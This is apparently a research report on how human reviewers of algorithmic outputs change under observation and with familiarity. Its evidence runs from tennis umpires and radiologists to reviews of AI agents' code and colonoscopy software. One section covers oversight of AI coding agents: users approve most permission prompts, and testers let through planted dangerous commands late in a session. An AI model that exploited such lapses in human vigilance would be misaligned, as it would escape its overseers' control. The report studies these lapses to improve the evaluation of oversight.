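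The shift was larger in the later part of the challenge period, from mid-2007 to 2008, than in the earlier part. Among balls within 20 mm of the line, the share called in had been falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before challenges began and rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month afterwards. This looks more like umpires gradually learning which mistake causes trouble than a burst of extra care, which would have faded. However, Almog and colleagues caution that they cannot separate growing experience from other changes over those years.

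Almog and colleagues note other limits on their findings. The tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the data do not identify individual umpires. The umpires were experienced officials making fast visual judgments in public, and the design cannot show how much the publicity mattered or whether human correction would have had the same effect. Hawk-Eye is also nearly always right, and they think their results are most likely to apply to other highly accurate systems, since a worker overruled by a less reliable algorithm can dispute its judgment or blame the reversal on its errors.

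Human review usually involves an algorithm with a substantial error rate, and the human makes the final decision. The tennis result applies best to a trial in which an outcome assessor tells reviewers about their mistakes, because those reviewers, like the umpires, would learn which kind of mistake gets them into trouble. Almog and colleagues point to early research showing that umpires in baseball, which introduced a similar challenge system in 2026, also shifted their calls under the pressure of challenges.

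### Catching more errors and spoiling more right answers

The umpires mostly shifted their decision threshold. A reviewer of algorithmic decisions has a threshold too, because she overrides an output when she is suspicious enough of it. If being watched makes her examine cases more closely, she may get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. But if it only makes her quicker to override, she will catch more errors and also change more correct outputs.

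In the earlier example, the algorithm is wrong on 5% of 10,000 cases. The standard signal-detection model assumes that the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width, centred higher, for wrong ones. If her ability to tell right from wrong stays the same and only her threshold for overriding moves, her wrongful-override rate determines her capture rate.

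| Reviewer's threshold | Capture rate | Wrongful-override rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (more deferential) | 49.2% | 1% | 246 | 95 | 151 |
| Original | 60.0% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 110 |
| Lower (more sceptical) | 74.6% | 5% | 373 | 475 | −102 |

The sceptical reviewer catches 73 more errors than before but makes the final decisions worse than the algorithm's own. The deferential reviewer catches fewer errors but does more good. A researcher who reported only the share of errors caught would wrongly rank the sceptical reviewer higher and conclude that observation had improved review when it had made review harmful.

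This ranking assumes that all errors are equally bad. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the sceptical reviewer is the best of the three. Almog and colleagues found the same dependence when they calculated the value of Hawk-Eye. If both kinds of wrong call were equally bad and corrections had no downside, the system was worth about 32% more when they allowed for the umpires' changed behaviour than when they held the umpires' calls fixed. Once an uncorrected wrong "in" was more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected wrong "out", allowing for the changed behaviour made the system worth less.

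### When agreeing is easier to defend

Observation can also make reviewers more likely to follow the algorithm. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a recorded warning leaves evidence against herself, but if she follows the algorithm and is wrong, she can cite its advice in her defence.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether being watched changes how radiologists check AI results. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the later sessions they saw answers they believed came from commercial AI programs, but the researchers had invented the answers and made 12 of them wrong. The researchers told the radiologists in one session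 that the AI's results would be saved, and in another that the results would not be saved.

| Wrong AI answer | Radiologist wrong, no AI | Wrong, AI result not saved | Wrong, AI result saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient marked abnormal (8 cases) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Cancer marked normal (4 cases) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The AI's wrong answers misled radiologists in both conditions, but slightly more when they believed its result would be saved in the file. For healthy patients, radiologists corrected 19.5% of the AI's false alarms when they believed the result would not be saved and 14.0% when they believed it would. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI is the legally safe option once its answer is on record.

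The experiment is small. One of the six radiologists saw through the cover story, so the researchers analysed only the other five, who gave 40 readings of the eight false alarms in each session. The difference between saving and not saving the result is therefore about two readings. It was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the corresponding difference for missed cancers was not (p = 0.13). The radiologists also faced no legal risk, and Bernstein and colleagues think this probably made the effect smaller than it would be in a hospital. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

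Almog and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alex Albright that fits the same explanation. Lenient bail recommendations influenced judges even when the information about risk stayed the same, which suggests that the recommendations protected judges from blame for releasing someone.

But reviewers may also worry about looking dependent on a machine. In Almog's earlier experiments, people sometimes disregarded an AI's recommendations to protect their image, even when no money depended on what others thought. Workers relied on AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

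A reviewer who is being watched will probably try to avoid whichever mistake would be harder to explain. In a hospital, that may be dismissing a warning that turns out to be right. In an agency whose managers treat a low override rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, it may be never disagreeing with the algorithm.

The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Wilkins cites a review of accountability research that found the greatest benefits when people did not know the audience and learned, before deciding, that they would have to account for their decision. A chapter on the accountability of analysts from the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, similarly distinguishes audiences by whether people know their views beforehand and by whether they care about sound reasoning or correct answers. Accountability may therefore do less good in a trial whose reviewers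 can guess what the sponsor hopes to find.

### Knowing only that a study is running

None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of knowing that one is being studied. The umpires were doing their ordinary jobs, and the researchers analysed the records later. The radiologists and physicians knew in every session or group that they were taking part in research. Bernstein and colleagues also told the radiologists, falsely, that senior colleagues would compare their performance. If this made them more careful, it did so both when the AI's result was to be saved and when it was not, so it cannot explain the difference between those two sessions.

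Wilkins came closer to testing this. He had 40 people play a computer game that involved sharing resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both their own and the partner's scores. But people in the first group expected to justify themselves as well as to be studied, and nobody in either group was checking an algorithm's decisions. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

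In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists re-read, in a laboratory study without any algorithm, screening mammograms that they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another. This suggests that being studied does not always make people work better.

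The result does not show that being studied makes radiologists worse, because other conditions changed too. Readings in the laboratory, unlike those in the clinic, did not affect patients. *The "laboratory" effect* also describes the laboratory set as "enriched", which in such studies means that it contained more cancers than ordinary screening would. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory experiment on human review gives an upper limit on how well reviewers do at work. It is little guide to a trial in a working agency, where decisions still affect real people.

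The nearest evidence on study awareness alone is therefore still the peer-review trial, which found no effect. Trials of human review usually change more than awareness. Copying decisions from an existing log barely alters a reviewer's normal working conditions. Recording the algorithm's answer beside hers for the first time gives her a reason to agree with it, or to be seen disagreeing. If a panel sends her a list of her mistakes, the effect of that correction on her threshold could grow over the months, as it seems to have done among the umpires.

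## Does scrutiny fade as reviewers get used to the algorithm?

Scrutiny often seems to fade, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In software projects, courts and clinics, people treated an algorithm's output differently as they saw more of it. Most of the records show only people's choices, not whether the output was right, so a reviewer who approves more may have stopped looking or may have learned that the system needs less checking. One experiment did plant known errors, and the share that people caught fell steeply within a single working session.

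### Seven months of reviewing code by AI agents

Programmers propose changes to a shared codebase by submitting a pull request, which someone else usually reviews before the changes are added. AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin now submit pull requests too. A reviewer can approve a request, ask for changes, or comment without doing either.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, from about seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. They collected the records afterwards, so reviewers' awareness of being studied cannot explain the trend.

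| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments (attached to particular lines of code) per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over early and late reviews. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

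The trend might have come from something that changed for everyone in 2025. To check, Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the number of reviews the person had done and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. This suggests that the trend came from experience, but experience and date are hard to separate in one person's record because every later review also has a later date.

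To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards all code, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written requests in the same code repositories. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human requests and 30.7% of the agents'. Approval of human requests had fallen to 29.1% by June, while approval of agent requests had risen to 41.7% by July. This is good evidence against a general increase in leniency, although it compares monthly averages and does not follow individual reviewers over time.

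The requests had not become smaller either, as the median number of lines changed barely moved. But size is only a rough guide to how hard code is to check, and it doesn't indicate whether the code works.

By contrast, the median wait between the opening of a request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues think requests sat longer in a growing queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. That is possible, but the records do not include reading time.

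The main weakness is that Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. All the main agents were updated during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would still have inspected it as closely, and they take the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection. But the drop is weak evidence of this, because reviewers mostly comment on problems and questions, and someone who reads every line of a faultless change has little to write. The reviewers whose approval rose most also had the largest drop in comments, but better code would produce that pattern too.

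Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used the same dataset and added an outside control group. She compared 669 developers before and after AI agents arrived in their repositories with 228 developers in repositories without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, and Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Her result weakens the case that reviewing agents' code made people careless, though it does not refute Yu and colleagues, who found approval rising for agents' code while it fell for human code.

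### Judges and doctors who stopped responding

In 2011, Kentucky made a pretrial risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased pretrial releases. The changes then faded as judges went back to their old habits.

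According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen 37 points if judges had always followed the tool. The median judge overruled the tool's default recommendation, release without money bail, in about two thirds of these cases. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose with the releases, so a judge could reasonably have thought the tool too lenient.

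Doctors' responses to computer alerts can also fade. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, studied electronic health record (EHR) alerts that told doctors when a patient might suit a research trial. Doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. The rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks, but after 36 weeks it was still between 30 and 40%, higher than the researchers had expected.

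*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes this decline as 2.7% a week, but 2.7% every two weeks fits better. Starting from 50%, the two-week rate leaves about 31% after 36 weeks, while the weekly rate leaves about 19%.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss alerts. One is overload, in which people receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. They used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. Each year, the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and accepted about one in five. They also received about 1,000 drug-safety alerts and accepted fewer than 1%.

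The results support the overload explanation. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitization in six reminders that the clinics had introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, followed this pattern, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell.

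Six reminders are a small sample, and the clinics had used the same record system since 2003. Many clinicians therefore already knew the format of a new reminder, and they may have become used to reminders in general long before the study began. The doctors in Embi and Leonard's study may have been reacting to a newer kind of alert.

Code reviewers drifted towards accepting the algorithm's output, while judges and doctors drifted towards ignoring it. They may all have moved towards whatever took the least effort. Approving a pull request ends the review, dismissing an alert closes the window, and a judge who ignores a score can decide as before. If so, familiarity lowers the capture rate where accepting is easiest and raises the wrongful-override rate where rejecting is easiest.

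### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before each action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions were probably safe, so this rate does not show that users weren't looking. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, so they evidently still used their judgment when they had something substantial to review.

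By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all prompts. The approval rate for the remaining prompts therefore overstates how much people checked, because it leaves out everything they had decided not to check.

Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passed 40% by the time users had completed around 750 sessions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which the Greek Courier blog reposted, Anthropic describes the shift as a steady build-up of trust, but adds that part of it may be users changing the default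 setting to suit their preferences as they learn what Claude can do.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. To tell whether this is better or worse than approving each step, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions each group let through.

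### Losing attention within a session

People watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it can set in within half an hour.

An experiment by Anthropic may show scrutiny fading as reviewers get used to the algorithm. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts.

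Reviewers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The rate was about 17% for commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The result needs some caution because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. If people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before it, the late group would contain more careless testers. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check, and it gives no wrongful-override rate for the testers. Even so, the low capture rate among people who knew they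 were being evaluated shows that observation does not guarantee careful checking.

Researchers need the time and order of each review to distinguish fatigue from slower changes in attention. If fatigue is the cause, the capture rate should recover after a break and start high again the next morning. If people are instead growing used to the system over weeks, each session should start lower than the one before.

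### Rare errors and justified trust

Reviewers may also miss errors because they rarely see them. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is partly reasonable, because a suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm when errors are rare.

The signal-detection model from the tennis discussion shows how much difference this can make. The reviewer there could catch 60% of errors while changing 2% of right outputs. In this example, her ability stays fixed and she sets her threshold for overriding to leave the fewest wrong decisions.

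| Algorithm's error rate | Best capture rate | Wrongful-override rate | Wrong decisions left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 0.8% | 346 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 88 |

When the algorithm improves, the reviewer's best capture rate falls by more than half. If she kept her old threshold, she would correct 45 of the 100 remaining errors but create about 75 new ones. That would leave about 130 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if the algorithm decided alone. A falling capture rate can therefore be the right response to a better algorithm.

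This holds only if all errors are equally bad. When a missed error can destroy a company's data and a needless override only means a second try, a reviewer should stay suspicious even if errors are rare. The testers' 13.6% therefore looks like a failure, even though most of the prompts they saw were harmless.

To test whether growing trust is justified, researchers need an independent judgment of the algorithm's outputs in each period, including those that reviewers accepted. For code, they could track how often developers later had to repair or remove what reviewers had approved. If the trust is justified, the algorithm's error rate should have fallen, or reviewers should have reduced their scrutiny mainly for the kinds of case it handles well. Reviewers who have simply stopped looking will approve more of everything, including cases the algorithm handles poorly.

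Unlike familiarity with the algorithm, the rarity of errors should lower the capture rate from early on, without weeks of exposure, and the rate should recover if errors become common again. A researcher could test this by giving equally experienced reviewers streams of cases with different shares of wrong outputs.

### Habituation and workload

Habituation, as used in this report, depends on a reviewer's past exposure to the system. Overnight rest should not undo it, and it should appear even if the algorithm's error rate and the reviewer's caseload stay the same. The clearest evidence would come from giving the same cases on the same day to newcomers and to people who have used the system for months. If the experienced reviewers catch fewer errors, the date and the algorithm's quality cannot explain the difference. Start dates would have to be randomized, because people who volunteer for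 a new system, or stay with it, may differ from the rest. A later section covers trials that stagger start dates in this way.

Workload can produce the same decline in scrutiny if more cases arrive as the system spreads. The growing wait for code reviews in Yu and colleagues' data would fit this explanation. A researcher can check by comparing busy days with quiet ones. If workload is the cause, scrutiny should recover when the queue shortens, however long the reviewer has used the system.

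In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. Acceptance depended instead on how many reminders they got per visit and how many of those were repeats. Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which its pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%.

More recent studies also link fatigue to the volume and relevance of alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Those who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. The researchers collected data at one point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so the alerts may not have caused the difference.

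Asking reviewers whether they are tired of a system may not help much in judging whether their scrutiny has faded. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, doctors blamed fatigue on irrelevant alerts, bad timing, time pressure and too much information. But some felt less fatigue from alerts they considered useless, because they had stopped relying on them. A reviewer who has given up on a system might therefore report no fatigue.

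Acceptance rates can also change because the mix of reviewers changes. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the nurse practitioners' share of the sample rose from 11% in 2010 to 17% in 2013. This could raise the clinics' average even if nobody changed their behaviour. Researchers can rule out this explanation by following individuals over time, as Yu and colleagues did.

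### Learning where the algorithm fails, and losing the skill to notice

Reviewers can also improve with exposure. The tennis umpires gradually shifted their calls towards the mistake that was easier to correct, and child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Both groups had information beyond the algorithm's output. The umpires saw their errors on a screen, and the hotline staff could see details of the case.

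In a Kenyan study, clinicians left an AI tool's alerts unresolved in fewer visits after an introductory period. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, which checked their notes during the visit and showed a red alert when it found a serious problem. During the introductory period, these clinicians left red alerts unresolved in roughly 35 to 40% of visits, about the same rate at which the control group's notes would have triggered them. Later their rate fell to about 20%, while the control group's stayed near 40%.

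Practice was not the only cause of the improvement. Penda also assigned colleagues to encourage use of the tool, measured how clinicians used it, and rewarded those who used it well. The clinician decided first and the software then commented on the decision, which reverses the order in human review. The fall in unresolved alerts shows that clinicians paid more attention to the tool, but not that they got better at spotting its mistakes. It also suggests that managers can reverse a slow start, and that a trial limited to the first weeks can understate what people will do with a system.

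To show that reviewers are learning, and not just overriding more often, a researcher has to find that they catch a larger share of the algorithm's errors without a matching rise in wrongful overrides. Learning should also be strongest on mistakes like those the reviewer has seen before and found out about. In many jobs, nobody tells reviewers which of their decisions were wrong, so they have little to learn from.

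Exposure to an algorithm can also erode the skill that review depends on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

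The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention and searched less well without it. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain some of the drop. They also measured how well doctors found polyps unaided, not how well they noticed polyps the software had missed, although both tasks require much the same skill.

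A reviewer who has lost skill, rather than attention, will miss errors even when she is rested and trying hard. Researchers could test for loss of skill by having reviewers regularly decide some cases without the algorithm and comparing their accuracy with that of colleagues who never used it. If the reviewers' unaided accuracy falls while their colleagues' does not, reminding them to concentrate is unlikely to be enough.

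## How far can a short trial overstate what review achieves in routine use?

A short trial can greatly overstate the settled capture rate if reviewers' extra care takes months to fade, but hardly at all if it fades in days. None of the studies described so far tracked a capture rate from the start of a trial until it levelled off, so researchers can only estimate with a model how large the error might be. Researchers have compared trials with routine use for software that helps doctors find polyps, but that software does a different job from the algorithms in human review.

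### A model of fading scrutiny

Suppose reviewers catch a share c₀ of the algorithm's errors on the first day and eventually settle at c∞, and that the gap between the two shrinks by the same proportion every month. After t months the capture rate is

c(t) = c∞ + (c₀ − c∞)·exp(−t/τ)

The constant τ is the time the gap takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. A trial of length T usually reports one capture rate for its whole run. If errors arrive evenly, that figure is the average of c(t), which comes from integrating the curve from 0 to T and dividing by T:

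c∞ + (c₀ − c∞)·(τ/T)·(1 − exp(−T/τ))

Suppose reviewers start at 60% and settle at 30%, with τ at three months. Nobody has estimated these numbers from data. Each row of the table assumes that the algorithm makes 500 errors during the trial.

| Length of trial | Capture rate the trial reports | Capture rate on the last day | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | 51% | 278 |
| 3 months | 49% | 41% | 245 |
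| 6 months | 43% | 34% | 215 |
| 12 months | 37% | 31% | 187 |
| 24 months | 34% | 30% | 169 |
| Steady state | 30% | 30% | 150 |

The three-month trial overstates the settled rate by 19 points. With 500 errors, its confidence interval would run from about 45% to 53%, which excludes the settled rate. Lengthening the trial reduces the excess slowly. Once the trial's length T is several times τ, the excess is roughly (c₀ − c∞)·τ/T, so doubling T halves it.

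The size of the overstatement depends on the trial's length relative to τ. The doctors in Arusha got used to their observer within about 15 patients. If reviewers adjusted that quickly, with a τ of three days, a three-month trial would overstate the capture rate by only one point.

A short trial also gives little information about the catch rate reviewers will eventually reach. Suppose a second group also starts by catching 60% of errors, but its rate declines towards zero, with τ at about 7.9 months. At three months both groups catch 41%, and before then their rates never differ by more than 1.5 points, so a trial of that length with 500 errors could not distinguish them. After a year, the first group catches 31% and the second 13%.

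The model covers only reactions that fade during the trial. A longer trial does not correct for reviewers who stay careful to the end because they fear for their jobs. Reviewers may also improve as they learn. If they start at 40% and rise to 60% at the same speed, a three-month trial measures 47% and understates what review will achieve.

### When a falling capture rate matters

A lower capture rate does not necessarily make review less valuable, because reviewers who scrutinize less usually spoil fewer correct outputs too. In the running example, the algorithm is wrong on 5% of 10,000 cases. The table shows what happens in four scenarios where the capture rate falls from 60% to 30%.

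| Reviewers | Capture rate | Wrongful-override rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 110 |
| Equally skilled, but slower to override | 30% | 0.2% | 150 | 22 | 128 |
| Slower to override and a little less attentive | 30% | 0.5% | 150 | 48 | 102 |
| Approve half of all cases without looking | 30% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 55 |
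| Miss more errors, override right outputs as often as before | 30% | 2% | 150 | 190 | −40 |

Halving the capture rate means 150 fewer corrections, but the net gain from review stays the same if the wrongful-override rate also falls by about 1.6 percentage points. If that rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the net gain drops only from 110 to about 102.

When review adds more errors than it corrects, fading scrutiny can reduce the harm. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors but change 5% of correct outputs add a net 175 errors. If they stop looking at half of the cases, the net increase is half as large.

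These comparisons again treat all errors as equally bad. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as spoiling a right output, a fall in the capture rate from 60% to 30% almost exactly halves the value of review, even though the share of right outputs spoiled also falls, from 2% to 0.5%. A misleadingly high capture rate therefore matters more to an agency that mainly worries about rare, serious mistakes than to one that wants the lowest error count.

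### Colonoscopy software in trials and in routine use

Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera image during a colonoscopy and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The software assists the endoscopist, who still searches for polyps and decides what to remove, rather than making decisions for a human to check. Studies of it therefore do not measure a capture rate, but they are useful for comparing trials with routine use because researchers have tested the software both in many randomized trials and in hospitals that simply made it available.

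The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled the randomized trials, and HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (2024) reports their results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy in real-world clinical practice* (Wei, Fay and colleagues, 2023) pools non-randomized studies, as does the work by Harsh Patel's team that MDedge describes in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice*.

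ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) covers a randomized trial in five German private practices. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) studied a three-month tryout at Stanford. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) compared the six months before a Melbourne hospital introduced the software with the six months after.

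| Evidence | Detection rate with software | Without software | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 randomized trials, 36,201 cases | 44.7% | 36.7% | Rate ratio 1.21 |
| 12 non-randomized studies (Wei and colleagues) | 36.3% | 35.8% | Risk ratio 1.13 (1.01 to 1.28) |
| 8 non-randomized studies (Patel and colleagues) | 44% | 38% | Risk ratio 1.11 (0.97 to 1.28) |
| German private practices, 914 patients | 34.5% | 32.9% | No significant difference (p = 0.66) |
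| Stanford | 40.1% | 41.8% | Odds ratio 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56), allowing for trends at other units |
| Melbourne, four endoscopists who used it in most procedures | 41.9% | 29.0% | Odds ratio 1.77 (1.13 to 2.75) |
| Melbourne, two endoscopists who always used it | 58.1% | 64.2% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.54 to 1.11) |

On these figures, the software raised detection by about 21% in trials and by 11 to 13% in routine use, so the trials may have overstated the gain by a factor of nearly two. But both intervals for routine use include 1.21, so the gain there could be as large as in the trials. Patel and colleagues concluded that the software did not improve detection in routine use, which is too strong a conclusion from a ratio of 1.11 with such a wide interval. The two teams may also have pooled some of the same studies, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

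In Wei and colleagues' analysis, the raw percentages are half a point apart, while the risk ratio corresponds to a 13% gain. The two can differ because the raw percentages mix patients from hospitals with very different detection rates. The ratio is the better guide because it is calculated by comparing patients within each study and then averaging the results.

Patel and colleagues have another reason for doubt. A third of their studies favoured the control arm, whereas none of the 20 randomized trials in an earlier pooled analysis did.

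The single studies are too small to show whether the pooled trials overstate the gain in routine use. In the German trial, a rough calculation from the published percentages puts the difference between −4.5 and +7.7 points, so the true gain could be almost as large as the 8 points in the pooled trials. The pooled trial result, an odds ratio of about 1.39, also lies inside the interval reported by Ladabaum and colleagues, although they write that their results "contrast sharply" with the randomized trials.

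### Why might the software do better in trials?

Ladabaum and colleagues note that endoscopists in the randomized trials knew the hypotheses, could not be blinded, and must have realised that they could influence results on a new technology. These endoscopists may therefore have exposed the bowel wall more thoroughly or examined polyps more carefully. At Stanford, the researchers told the endoscopists nothing about their hypotheses, gave only the standard startup training, and analysed the records after returning the devices. Patel and colleagues make a similar argument about pressure on trial endoscopists to show a benefit.

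Endoscopists work in both arms of a colonoscopy trial, unlike in a trial with an automated-only arm, so awareness inflates the gain only if they try harder when the software is on or search less carefully when it is off. Both are plausible, but comparing trials with routine use cannot show whether either happened. A trial with a sham system, covered in the next section, tests this more directly.

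The German trial is evidence that awareness is not the whole explanation, because its examiners were also in a randomized trial and the software still made little difference.

Another possibility is that doctors in routine practice leave the software off. Douglas Rex's *Another Real-World U.S. Trial of Computer-Aided Detection Fails To Impress* describes a study in which 23 endoscopists at one American centre switched it on in 52.1% of cases. If the software added 8 points whenever it was on, using it in about half of cases would add about 4 points overall, which a small study could easily miss. But the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not rise significantly even in the screening and surveillance cases where the software was on. Low use cannot explain the Stanford result either, because endoscopists there used the software in 97.2% of eligible procedures.

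In the study that Rex describes, 62.5% of the endoscopists expected the software to improve detection before it arrived, and 23.5% did afterwards. Most complained of false alarms. A trial that ended while they were still enthusiastic might have produced a better result, though the survey measured their opinions and not how carefully they searched.

Some routine-use studies compare patients seen before and after the software was introduced, and the two groups may differ. In Melbourne, the later patients were almost four years older on average, and more of them had iron deficiency, which can be a sign of bowel disease. The four endoscopists whose detection rate rose did 393 procedures in the earlier period and only 105 in the later one, so their mix of cases may have changed. When Rao and colleagues left out colonoscopies done to investigate symptoms or test results, the rise for these endoscopists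 shrank to 3 percentage points, from 47% to 50%, and was no longer significant. But only 44 later procedures remained, so this is weak evidence that the software did nothing. The hospital had no log of when the software was on, and nurses estimated each endoscopist's use from memory.

Historical controls can hide a gain as well as create an apparent one. To account for this, Ladabaum and colleagues compared the change at the unit that had the software with the change at five units that did not. Detection fell slightly at the first unit, but by less than the trend at the others would predict (odds ratio 1.14). Wei and colleagues found a significant gain in prospective studies but not in retrospective ones. The ratios were similar, at 1.15 and 1.12, so the difference in significance comes mostly from the width of the confidence intervals.

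Highly skilled endoscopists may have little to gain from the software. The two in Melbourne who always used it already found adenomas in 64% of patients. The ten German examiners had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies, but they may still have had room to improve. Their detection rate without the software was 32.9%, below the average of 36.7% in the pooled trials, although their patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. At Stanford, even the third of endoscopists with the lowest detection rates did not clearly benefit.

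Ladabaum and colleagues also suggest that endoscopists may have relied on the software and searched less thoroughly, which would cancel part of its benefit. On this account, the software works as well in routine practice as in trials, but the endoscopists' own scrutiny fades. The Stanford tryout lasted only three months, so if this happened there, it happened quickly.

Awareness probably accounts for some of the gap, because it fits the Stanford result better than low use or skill does. But the gap is uncertain, and the German trial shows that the setting can matter as much as the design. Halving the gain measured in a trial is a reasonable first guess for this software in routine use, but it would be a poor rule for human review, where the task is different and nobody has made the same comparison.

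### Removing the reviewer after early checks

Some programmes plan to remove human review once a small number of early cases have gone well. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. It asks patients about side effects and changes in their health, checks pharmacy records, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

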